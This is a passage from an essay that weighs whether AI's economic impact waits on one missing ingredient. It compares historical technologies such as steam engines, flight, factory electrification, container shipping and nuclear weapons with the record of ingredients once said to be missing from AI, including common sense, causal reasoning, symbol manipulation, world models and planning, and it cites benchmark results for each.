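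In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel rejects the first explanation, calling slow diffusion "cope for missing capabilities". Firms hire people all the time without reorganizing, and skilled immigrants find useful work quickly. An AI system with human abilities should be easier to take on than a new employee, because it could read a firm's messages and files in minutes, and the firm could copy one that already worked well.

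This is a strong argument about an AI that can do everything an employee can, but it does not show that firms already get as much value from today's AI as its skills allow. The startup experiment shows that firms can get more from the same models. The two explanations are also connected, since firms have to reorganise around AI largely because it can't learn their routines as a new employee would. An AI that could learn them could remove much of the need to reorganise.

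### When a gap closes

If reorganisation is the main obstacle, adding a missing skill to a model should change little at first. Gains would then spread over several years and differ widely between firms using the same model. If missing skills are the main obstacle, many firms should benefit within months of the same release, including firms that have changed nothing else. The startup experiment held the models constant and varied the organisation. A more direct test of the missing-piece argument would take similar firms, keep their routines the same, and give only some of them a model with the new skill.

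Workarounds shrink the later jump if human help is cheap and the amount of work is fixed. A firm that prepares accounts for 50 clients gets most of the possible saving from the first eight steps. But if the firm could find thousands more clients at a lower price, the human steps would limit its growth, and much of the gain would have to wait until AI could do them. Even then, a firm may delay the gain by keeping its briefings and checks out of habit.

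The largest gain comes when the job no longer needs a person, which requires the firm to automate the last two steps and stop checking the AI's work. In Lijo's model, the best amount of checking falls gradually as AI improves. Suppose a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error and ten to repair it, and each missed error leads to ten hours of extra work. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes checking each piece of work if 10% contain an error, less than a minute if 1% do, and no time if fewer than about 0.85% do.

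A new skill could push the error rate below that threshold overnight, but the firm would not know it. To be 95% confident, it would have to check about 352 pieces of work and find no errors. A firm that produces 20 a week would need four months, although an AI company that pooled results from many customers doing the same kind of work could find out in days.

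## Past technologies that waited for one component

Firms are still learning what AI can do for them, but historians can trace older technologies from the first prototype to everyday use. In several cases, most of the components worked before the last one was available.

| Technology | What was missing | What already worked | First effect on performance | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam power | A way to condense steam without cooling the cylinder | Pumping engines in mines | Fuel use fell by more than half | About 80 years to its largest effect on growth |
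| Powered flight | Control and a light engine | Wings | Flights of a few hundred feet | 16 years to a non-stop Atlantic crossing |
| Electric factories | A layout suited to separate motors | Motors and generators | Small savings in energy | About 40 years to its main effect on growth |
| Container shipping | Standard boxes and suitable ports | Ships, trucks and cranes | Loading costs fell by 97% on one ship | Over a decade to wide international use |
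| Nuclear weapons | Knowledge of fission, and material for it | Aircraft and ordinary explosives | Power per unit of weight rose over 2,000-fold | Three weeks from first test to use |

### Steam power

The first steam engines pumped water out of mines. Thomas Savery's, from about 1700, filled a vessel with steam and then cooled it, so that air pressure pushed water up into the partial vacuum. It burned a lot of coal and could draw water up only about 20 feet. Thomas Newcomen's engine of the 1710s used the vacuum to move a piston, which worked a pump through a rocking beam and could drain much deeper mines. But every stroke heated and cooled the cylinder, which wasted most of the fuel.

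In 1769, James Watt patented a steam engine that condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot. The boiler, piston, beam and pump already worked, which makes the separate condenser a good candidate for a missing piece. According to *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003), a Newcomen engine needed about 30 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour, and Watt's needed 12.5. Higher steam pressure later cut the figure to 5 pounds, and then to 2 by the early 20th century. Watt's improvement was therefore about as large, proportionally, as each of the two that followed.

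Engineers could also get part of the gain without the condenser. *Smeaton vs Watt* (Masterton, 2024) describes how John Smeaton built an experimental Newcomen engine at his home and ran 130 tests on it, changing one thing at a time. Engineers measured an engine's "duty", the weight of water it could raise by one foot with a bushel of coal. According to Grace's Guide's *Long Benton Colliery*, an engine that Smeaton designed in 1774 had a duty of 9.1 million pounds, compared with 4.6 million for the one it replaced.

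*A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* gives an average duty of 5.6 million pounds for 15 older engines near Newcastle in 1769 and 19.6 million for 17 of Watt's engines in Cornwall in 1793. Watt's engines were thus about 3.5 times as good as the ordinary older ones but only about twice as good as Smeaton's. Smeaton also put the difference at double, though Masterton puts it at three times. Smeaton's careful tuning of the old design made the later jump smaller, as the diary did for the office assistant.

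Watt's invention needed another component to work well, an accurately bored cylinder, which the ironmaster John Wilkinson learned to make in the mid-1770s. Sales of the engine began in 1776. Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, charged customers a share of their fuel savings, and Smeaton complained in an anonymous letter that this made the new engine more expensive than the old one.

Crafts gives figures for how slowly steam power spread in Britain.

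| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 (cost: 1910) | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 |

Steam took about 60 years after Watt's patent to catch up with water power. Crafts estimates that steam engines and railways together added 0.01 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker between 1760 and 1800, and 0.38 points between 1850 and 1870. High-pressure engines were not profitable in textile mills until the 1840s, when better boilers became available.

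People also needed time to learn how to build and run steam engines well. Kitsikopoulos (2017), in *British engineering skills in the age of steam*, found records of just over a dozen engineers who built engines between 1706 and 1775. He compared the fuel use of working engines with what experts of the time considered ideal. For the first 25 years after each type of engine appeared, the gap did not consistently shrink.

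### Why the bottleneck moves

In *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electricity supply, the historian Thomas Hughes called a part like Newcomen's wasteful cylinder a reverse salient, after the military term for a section of an advancing front line that has fallen behind. Inventors concentrate on the lagging part because it limits everything else. Thomas Edison's direct-current system, for example, had good lamps and generators but could not cheaply supply customers more than a mile or so from the power station. Alternating current solved the distance problem, but the lack of a good alternating-current motor then became the obstacle, until Nikola Tesla and others developed one.

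Hughes's idea implies that fixing one weakness will expose another. Suppose a system follows the weakest-link rule and its four parts score 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Raising the worst part to 0.9 raises the system only to 0.5, because the second-worst part now limits it.

The main obstacle to better steam engines changed over time. It was first how high they could pump water, then fuel consumption, then producing rotary motion smooth enough to drive machinery, and finally making boilers that could withstand high pressure. This sequence is easier to see in hindsight, because a historian who knows which invention came next can usually find a weakness that it fixed. Engineers at the time may have disagreed about what was holding them back.

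### Powered flight

Powered flight needed both an engine and a way to control the aircraft. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had an excellent engine of about 50 horsepower in 1903, but his aircraft twice fell into the Potomac River. The Wright brothers had first learned to control gliders by twisting the wings and moving a rudder. Their mechanic then built them a light engine of only about 12 horsepower, and the Wrights flew nine days after Langley's second crash. Langley's much better engine had not been enough, although control was not his aircraft's only problem, since it was also structurally weak.

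The Wrights' longest flight that day covered 852 feet. This was a real change from no powered flight to some, but the aircraft had almost no practical use. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that the first version of a new device is almost always terrible. Builders concentrate on the one thing they need to achieve and neglect the rest.

A much larger jump came 16 years later, in 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across the Atlantic without stopping, averaging about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts this as about 350 years of progress at once. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that the Wrights' aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, similar to the fastest ocean liners a few years later. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have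 been only about six years ahead of the trend in crossing speeds. But aircraft lacked the range, and while they did, their speed increased much more quickly than that of ships.

Alcock and Brown's transatlantic flight is a clear historical example of the missing-piece pattern. Aircraft were already fast enough but lacked a ship's range. The flight is also a real case of the "uneven skills" argument that AI Impacts doubted. But the airspeed record had no discontinuity of more than ten years' progress until 1956, so anyone who followed aircraft speed and range could have seen the jump coming. The economic gain took longer. Alcock and Brown flew a modified bomber, and airlines did not offer regular transatlantic passenger flights by aeroplane until 1939.

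### Electric motors and shipping containers

Sometimes the new component works well but everything around it has to change. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used the electrification of factories to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity more. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners had to place machines near the shafts, often on several floors, even if that meant moving materials back and forth.

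*Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes how factories adopted electric motors in three stages. Factories first used a large electric motor to turn the old shafts, then gave each group of machines a smaller motor and a shorter shaft, and finally gave every machine its own motor. Electricity saved a little energy, but the larger gain came from reorganising the factory, for example by arranging machines in the order of the work.

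Figures from Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*, imply that electric motors spread steadily through American factories, from about 5% of total horsepower in 1899 to 25% in 1909, 55% in 1919 and 82% in 1929. Devine (1983) gives a similar share for 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor. Productivity rose more abruptly. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated markedly after the First World War, as firms adopted factory designs based on electric power.

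That acceleration came decades after the motor, so it is evidence for strong complementarity but not for a quick gain when the component arrives. The gain appeared in individual factories as well as in national averages. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* used records from individual North Carolina factories between 1905 and 1926 and found that those that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that did not.

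Container shipping also had to wait for the rest of the transport system to adapt. In April 1956 the trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean sent 58 containers from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker, the *Ideal X*. Marc Levinson's history *The Box* (2006) reports that loading them cost about 16 cents a ton, compared with $5.83 for loose cargo on an ordinary ship. This saving applied to only one part of the journey.

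Shipping containers saved less money on a whole journey while most ports lacked suitable cranes and space. Shipping companies used containers of different sizes, so one company's container might not fit another's ship. Regular container services between the United States and Europe began only in 1966, and international agreement on standard sizes took until the end of that decade. Ports, railways and dockworkers' unions all had to adapt, and no single shipping company could make them do so.

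### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the strongest case for a jump. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. Grace puts the first nuclear weapons at about 4,500 times the power of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* equates this jump with around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks after its first nuclear test.

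A bomb with too little uranium or plutonium cannot sustain a chain reaction, so adding the last of the necessary material can turn a useless device into one that destroys a city. As AI Impacts points out, the jump in explosive power was so large mainly because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. If they had released only slightly more, the first bomb to cross the threshold would have been only slightly better than TNT.

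Building factories and producing fissile material took about 90% of the Manhattan Project's budget, which was about $26 billion in 2014 prices, so the material was hardly a small final component. Scientists developed the rest of the bomb in the same few years, so it was not already in ordinary use either. They also started late, since AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* notes that such a bomb was already worth building by the time anyone knew it was possible.

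The jump disappears when measured by cost. AI Impacts estimates that an additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,400. Including development, the first nine bombs cost $111,000 per ton of TNT replaced. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. A reader of *Observed patterns* objects that people can nearly always find some measure on which progress looks smooth. The objection is reasonable here because even an expensive bomb could change a war.

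*Observed patterns* also suggests why the first nuclear bomb was so effective when most first versions of a technology are poor. Fissile material was so scarce and expensive that engineers had a strong reason not to waste it on crude test devices. The laser had at least as great a physical advantage over earlier light sources, but trying new designs was cheap, so the first laser could be simple and not very useful.

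### How common large jumps are

AI Impacts at first confirmed only about five discontinuities, then carried out a larger survey of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. It collected data on 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, including 39 equal to at least a hundred years. Many of these came from short or noisy trends. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a century that was clearly outside the earlier trend.

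AI Impacts did not count how many of the ten came from adding one component, but Grace's descriptions allow a rough sorting.

| Kind of change | Events |
|---|---|
| Much larger or more extreme versions of familiar things | The Pyramid of Djoser, the ship *Great Eastern*, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun |
| New physics or materials | Nuclear weapons, a high-temperature superconductor |
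| Enough range for a fast vehicle to cross an ocean | The 1919 flight, the intercontinental missile |
| A link between working networks | The transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866 |

On a generous reading, the flight, the missile and the two cables fit the missing-piece pattern. The first cable connected telegraph systems that already worked on land, so short messages no longer had to spend more than a week on a ship. But a 98-word message took 16 hours, a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after about a month. AI Impacts counts the cable as a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of short messages. Yet it found no jump of ten years or more between 1840 and 2015 in a broader measure, which multiplies how much information a system can carry by the distance it can carry it.

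Jumps were also much more common in single features than in overall performance. Trends in features such as ship size averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while trends in how well a product did its main job, such as how much cotton a person could clean in a day, averaged 0.3. A plausible explanation from AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* is that people look hardest for improvements in the things they care about most and therefore find many small ones. If the same is true of AI, scores on a memory test are more likely to jump than the value of an accounting assistant.

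A new component can also start a period of faster progress. Of 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, 14 had a discontinuity at the time of at least one such change. In superconductors, for example, the highest working temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump and 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a jump in AI memory would be a reason to expect faster improvement soon afterwards.

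### The last pieces that people forget

Twelve of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied had at least one large, clear discontinuity. That is closer to an upper limit than a typical rate, because it chose technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. *A prior for technological discontinuities* discusses a broader sample of 50 technologies, 12 of which had a plausible big discontinuity. If a third of those held up under closer investigation, the rate would be four in 50, and one reply suggests that even this may be too high.

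An invention's fame is a poor guide to how abrupt its effects were. Penicillin transformed medicine, but syphilis deaths in the United States fell fastest slightly before it came into broad use, and an effective though unpleasant treatment already existed. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton cleaned per person, but the data are poor. American cotton production was growing just as fast before the gin, and people kept using other methods for at least 60 years after it.

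Components that were expected to complete a technology but changed little are hard to count, because few people write their histories. Suppose engineers identify 100 components as the last missing piece, and only ten prove transformative. If historians remember nine of those ten but only nine of the 90 disappointments, half of the remembered cases will be successes, although the true rate is one in ten. Langley's engine is remembered mainly because the Wrights succeeded in the same month. A fairer test would start with the components engineers said were missing at the time and follow every case, including those in which the component arrived and little changed.

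### What is different about software

An AI company can send a new skill to all its customers in a day, while a factory owner in 1910 had to buy motors and perhaps put up a new building. So the delays of 40 or 80 years are a poor basis for forecasting AI. Newer technologies seem to have had faster effects. Crafts cites estimates that computing and telecommunications added 0.68 percentage points a year to the growth of American output per worker between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain.

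Some delays remain even when an AI model can be copied. Each copy needs computing power, and someone has to build the data centres that supply it. An accounting assistant with newly added memory may still lack access to old files. As with shipping containers, a firm can change its own routines but cannot make its clients, banks and regulators change theirs. The wait is shorter if the systems around the model are ready first. A better model that uses the same tools and file formats as the old one can be used immediately, much as a new ship could be once ports had standard cranes.

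AI Impacts accepts that human-level software might spread very quickly if it appeared today, because it would be so much better than what most computers now do. But the fast spread would result from a large jump that had already happened. Fast copying also spreads partial solutions. Smeaton's improvements had to reach mines one engine at a time, while a useful way of keeping notes can reach every user of an AI assistant in its next update.

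Software developers can also try many crude versions cheaply, as the inventors of the laser could and the builders of the atomic bomb could not. Training a leading AI model is expensive, but testing a new memory method on a small model, or changing a scaffold, costs far less. A missing skill is therefore more likely to appear first in a weak form. The exception would be a skill that works only in the largest models, where each attempt costs so much that developers, like the bomb's designers, have reason to make the first one work well.

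## Ingredients once said to be missing from AI

The written record on AI allows that fairer test. Since 2018, prominent researchers have named ingredients that they said AI lacked, and each one can be followed whether or not it turned out to matter. Four of the five claims below concern ingredients that have since arrived at least in part, and none of those four proved to be the last one needed.

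### Common sense

*Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018), written at the US defence research agency DARPA, called common sense a "critical—but missing—component" of AI. The term covers knowledge that people rarely state, such as whether an elephant can fit through a doorway. Programmers had spent 35 years writing such knowledge into a system called Cyc as logical rules, but had not produced a generally useful service.

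Gunning also proposed two exams. One was a collection of question sets from the Allen Institute for AI about physical objects, social situations and other everyday matters. The other was a list of milestones that infants reach in their first 18 months, such as expecting an unsupported object to fall.

Language models now do well on the first kind of exam. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) reports that leading models are close to human level on most of the older common-sense tests. They reached that level through general training on text, whereas Gunning had imagined a separate "commonsense service" that other AI systems could consult.

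The scores mean less than Gunning might have hoped. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) gave 23 open models four of the older tests and eight other tasks that require the same kind of knowledge. After adjusting for each model's size and general ability, they found that scores on the older tests consistently predicted performance on only a few of the eight tasks, such as tracking a character's false beliefs.

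Tang wrote 100 new questions that people should find trivial. In one, someone has to return a rental car to an agency across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. GPT-4o answered 39.7% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 70.7%, a large improvement between generations. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, still answered only 80.3% correctly. But Tang had no formal measure of how people do, and based the questions on mistakes that models were already known to make, so the scores can't show how often a model lacks common sense in ordinary work.

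### Causal models

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) argued that human-level AI would require "equipping learning machines with causal reasoning tools." Pearl sorted questions into three levels: association (what seeing one thing tells us about another), intervention (what happens if we act), and counterfactuals (what would have happened if we had acted differently). No amount of data from one level can answer questions from a higher one.

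Suppose half of a firm's clients are careful and half are careless. The firm sends payment reminders to 10% of the careful clients and 90% of the careless ones. Careful clients pay on time 90% of the time without a reminder and 95% with one. For careless clients, the figures are 30% and 50%. In the firm's records, clients who got a reminder paid on time 54.5% of the time and the others 84%, so reminders seem to do harm. To find out what would happen if the firm reminded everyone, Pearl's method averages over the two kinds of client in their true proportions:

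P(on time | do(reminder)) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.725

If the firm reminded nobody, the figure would be 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60. Reminders help, although they appear to hurt in the raw records.

Pearl wrote that no learning machine of the time could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered before, so correct answers at the two higher levels would have counted as acquiring the missing ingredient. A 2023 test called CLadder contains about 10,000 questions from all three levels. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) explains that each question supplies the causal structure and numbers needed to answer it. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports original scores of 52.2% for GPT-3.5 and 62.0% for GPT-4. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports scores of 89–92% for three models trained to reason at length, though on only 100 questions.

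Pearl had changed his own view by then. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* describes a 2023 Amstat News interview, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, in which he accepted that a system can learn about causes from text because people have already described them there. Wu and Yu go further in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, concluding that models such as GPT-4 proved Pearl's criticism of AI wrong, but that his theory of causation is still valuable.

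### Symbol manipulation

Marcus (2020) wrote in *The Next Decade in AI*, "We must have the machinery of symbol-manipulation in our toolkit." Symbol manipulation means applying rules to variables. For example, the rule y = x + 2 works for every number, including numbers nobody has tried. Marcus wanted hybrid systems that combined such rules with neural networks.

One of his examples is a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers. If every number in its training data ends in 0, it copies 1110 correctly but turns 1111 into 1110. OpenAI's GPT-2 had similar trouble with arithmetic word problems. Given a prompt in which two of six frogs leave a log and three more join, it put the total at seventeen. AI would have the missing ingredient once a system could reliably apply an abstract rule outside the range of its training examples.

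Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran a similar test. They wrote 360 new planning problems in eight fields, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages, and replaced every meaningful name with a random string so that only the formal rules remained. GPT-4.1 solved none of the disguised problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 without any tools.

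Some of what Marcus wanted came from outside the model. Every computer program manipulates symbols in his sense, so a scaffold that lets a model write and run programs is a kind of hybrid. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports a similar arrangement, in which a team of agents works through a formal planning language. Such help is valuable only while the model lacks the ability itself. The arrangement raised GPT-5.4 to a perfect score on three of four sets of planning problems, but Gemini-3-flash, which already solved about 97% without it, gained almost nothing.

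### World models

A world model predicts the consequences of actions, as when a driver expects a car to skid on snow. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed that such models might be the key to human-level AI. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) suggests that training them may be "the main challenge toward real progress in AI over the next decades." LeCun compared AI systems with teenagers, who can learn to drive in about 20 hours.

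This ingredient has made the least progress by LeCun's standard. In the lecture slides *World Models*, LeCun (2026) grants that AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but says it still can't clear a dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours. He proposes a separate invention, his V-JEPA models, which learn from video by predicting abstract features of what is hidden or comes next rather than every pixel. According to the slides, these models have some common sense about physics, which bears on Gunning's infant milestones. The slides also describe early work on robot planning.

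General models may be gaining robotics skills by another route. Claude Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score on simulated robotics, although simulations are much more orderly than real settings such as kitchens.

### Reasoning at length

A slide by LeCun (2024) headed "What are we missing?" lists "Memory, Reasoning, Hierarchical Planning" alongside world models and common sense. He said at another talk that language models could not plan, according to Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*. Solving unfamiliar problems that take many steps would be a fair sign that a model can plan, and the planning community already had a way to measure this. Corrêa and colleagues tested language models on eight domains from a 2023 international planning competition and compared them with its winners.

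| System | Ordinary problems solved, of 360 | Disguised problems solved, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best specialised planner | 234 | 234 |

The rise from 20 to 205 is one of the clearest recorded jumps in a single skill. Corrêa and colleagues think that GPT-5's training for reasoning probably explains it. This training, reinforcement learning on written reasoning, is a stage added to general training, so reasoning built on general training but required more than making models larger.

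The table makes the jump look more sudden than it was, because it goes from GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, to GPT-5 and skips OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, such as o1 and o3-mini. The table includes more of Google's successive models, which improved in smaller steps.

Trained reasoning has helped some skills far more than others. In the ten-ability comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 scored four out of ten in mathematics and GPT-5 scored ten. Scores on causal questions rose from 62% to about 90%. But Tang compared the same models with and without extended thinking and found that it added only about three percentage points on the common-sense questions. It lowered GPT-5.4's score on everyday physics, though the test had only five such questions.

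The jump in skill also came well before any comparable jump in overall usefulness. Even for planning, the specialised programs usually need only seconds on a single processor, while the language models need large clusters of expensive chips, so few firms would replace the programs with the models. GPT-5, despite its full marks in mathematics, completed hardly any of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Scores on that test rose sharply only about a year later, after further improvements in vision, coding and tool use. Adding reasoning was therefore not enough by itself, though it may well have been necessary for that rise.

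### The record

| Ingredient | Claim | What would have counted | How it came | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Gunning, 2018 | Adult answers to everyday questions, and infant milestones | General training on text | Near human level on most older tests, 80% on new trick questions |
| Causal models | Pearl, 2018 | Correct answers about interventions and counterfactuals | Training on text, then on reasoning | High scores on one test, but critics dispute their meaning |
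| Symbol manipulation | Marcus, 2020 | Rules applied reliably beyond the training examples | Training on reasoning, plus programs run as tools | 231 of 360 disguised planning problems |
| World models | Meta AI, 2022 | Learning to drive in about 20 hours | Separate research, still under way | Early robot planning |
| Reasoning and planning | LeCun, 2024 | Solving unfamiliar problems with many steps | An extra stage of training | Level with the best specialised planners |

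Of these ingredients, only world models are being developed as a separate invention of the kind their advocate had in mind, and they are also the furthest from being achieved. The others came mostly from training that developers were already doing for several reasons, so partial versions were common. For example, GPT-4 was somewhat better than GPT-3.5 at causal questions, and reasoning models later did much better still.

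### Moving goals or new bottlenecks

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel writes that developers keep solving the bottlenecks he had thought it would be sufficient to solve, including general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning. If he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. It could not, and he now regards continual learning as the main gap.

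Someone who thinks AI is progressing quickly may see this as moving the goalposts. Patel defends it by saying that work turned out to require more than he had realised. He argues that fixing one bottleneck exposes the next, as happened with steam engines and power grids, whose lagging parts Hughes called reverse salients.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If critics are changing their standard, they should start mentioning the new gap only after the old one closes, and closing the new gap should add little to AI's output. If a new bottleneck has appeared, AI's failures should concentrate there, and fixing it should lead to noticeably more finished work.

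Some critics named their later objections early. LeCun used the example of the teenage driver in 2022, 2024 and 2026, and had memory on his list before the first reasoning models appeared. Marcus's 2020 paper listed four requirements: symbol manipulation, a large stock of knowledge, reasoning, and internal models of the world. Neither critic had promised that one ingredient would be enough. People who remember only the most famous item on such a list will think the goal has moved when the critic turns to the next.

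Common sense is a weaker case for the critics. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) criticized writers who called it the missing ingredient for not making clear what it would mean for an AI system to have it. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) said the term had become "a kind of umbrella for what's missing." If common sense means whatever AI still can't do, no system will ever acquire it. *Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025) still described AI as lacking it, and pointed to self-driving cars and abstract puzzles, which are very different from the question sets that Gunning proposed.

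Direct evidence for a newly exposed bottleneck comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They gave 11 small open models 1,040 questions about planning and looked for the formula that best explained which ones each model got right. The best fit used two abilities whose success rates multiply:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

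Each θ is a model's level in one ability, and each b is how much of that ability the question requires. The first ability is working out what a single action does, and the second is seeing which goals are reachable and what every route to a goal must pass through. Larger models and written reasoning improved the first ability but hardly changed the second. A scaffold that kept files of explored routes and dead ends did not generally help either.

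Suppose the first factor is 0.4 and the second is 0.3, so the model answers 12% of such questions correctly. Raising the first factor to 0.9 lifts the result to 27%. Even perfecting it would lift the result only to 30%, so a critic who had blamed the first ability would now be right to blame the second.

The multiplicative formula was only slightly better than a single ability at predicting answers the researchers had held back, with 86.1% correct compared with 84.7%. The largest models in the study had 27 billion parameters, and the results of Corrêa and colleagues suggest that leading models have at least partly overcome the second weakness. The study therefore shows how one bottleneck can hide behind another, but it doesn't identify what limits today's leading systems.

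The idea of successive bottlenecks fits reasoning well. Models that reasoned better became more valuable in mathematics and coding, and their remaining failures in long projects often involved memory, visual checking or learning from experience. The idea fits common sense less well, because much of the apparent shift between bottlenecks came from vague definitions and poor tests.

### Whether the ingredients are imitated

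Critics can argue that AI systems imitate a supposedly missing ingredient without having it, and that the old tests don't distinguish between the two. This is a better reply than naming another missing ingredient. Pearl once proposed a "mini-Turing test", in which a machine hears a simple story and has to answer questions about causes as well as a three-year-old would. Tiehen, in *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, expects language models to pass it eventually, but argues that they could do so without grasping interventions or counterfactuals. According to *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, this is possible because models can draw on causal knowledge that people have already written down.

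The best recent evidence for this reply is *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which shows that a system can do well on CLadder by exploiting patterns in how the questions were generated, without formal causal reasoning. The paper then tests leading models on CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactuals that uses abstract names. The models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is about chance and 29 to 44 percentage points below their CLadder scores. A general ability to reason about causes should have carried over to CounterBench.

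But a simple classifier trained only on CLadder, using only superficial features of the wording, scored 79.1% on CounterBench. A high score on CounterBench therefore wouldn't prove that a model understands causes, and it is less clear what a low score proves. The result is a good reason to distrust the 90% scores on CLadder, but a weaker reason to think that models can't reason about causes at all.

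The results on the disguised planning problems suggest the opposite. If a model relied on familiar words, its performance should have collapsed when those words were removed, as GPT-4.1's did. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems than before, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight fields from their structure alone, so it may have remembered similar puzzles from its training. But memory of familiar puzzles can't explain its results in the four fields it never recognised, where it solved 134 disguised problems, compared with 141 ordinary ones.

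A model can also have an ingredient and fail to use it. Huang and colleagues trained a simple statistical tool to judge, from the activity inside their small models, whether a proposed answer was valid. The tool was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the models' own judgements. Similarly, Tang suspects that models have learned that a car has to be at the car wash but don't apply this when the question seems to be about walking a short distance. Gaps of this kind might close quickly, because the developer would only need to teach a model to use what it already has.

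For a firm, a real ingredient differs from an imitation in unusual cases. An accounting assistant that only imitates causal reasoning may explain most late payments correctly, but then recommend that the firm stop sending reminders because clients who get them tend to pay late. Like the office assistant's diary, the imitation provides part of the value early, but if its failures are hard to predict, someone still has to check all its advice.

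### How much five claims can show

The five claims are a small sample, chosen because well-known people stated them clearly. The table omits tool use, which was added through software around the model, and the many proposed ingredients whose advocates people no longer quote. The cases also overlap. Meta AI's account of LeCun's proposal describes common sense as a collection of world models, so one advance could count as supplying both ingredients.

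The record is also weaker evidence against a missing piece than it looks. Under the weakest-link rule, only the last ingredient raises the value of the whole, so we should expect the earlier ones to arrive without a jump. The stronger evidence is that the earlier ingredients did make AI more valuable. Better reasoning made AI more useful to programmers and mathematicians while its memory was still poor, which couldn't have happened if every kind of work depended on every ingredient.

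The record does count against anyone's ability to recognise the last ingredient beforehand. A standard rule for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the results. With four arrivals and no general jump in usefulness, this rule gives the next candidate a one-in-six chance of causing such a jump. If the overlaps mean that there were only two independent cases, the chance is one in four. Both figures assume that the next candidate is no more likely to be the last ingredient than the earlier ones were, which becomes less plausible as AI runs out of obvious weaknesses.

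Patel's prediction for 2030 will be easier to judge than most of these claims because he defines general AI as the ability to completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. If agents learn well on the job by then but most office work still needs people, he will have been right to expect another gap.
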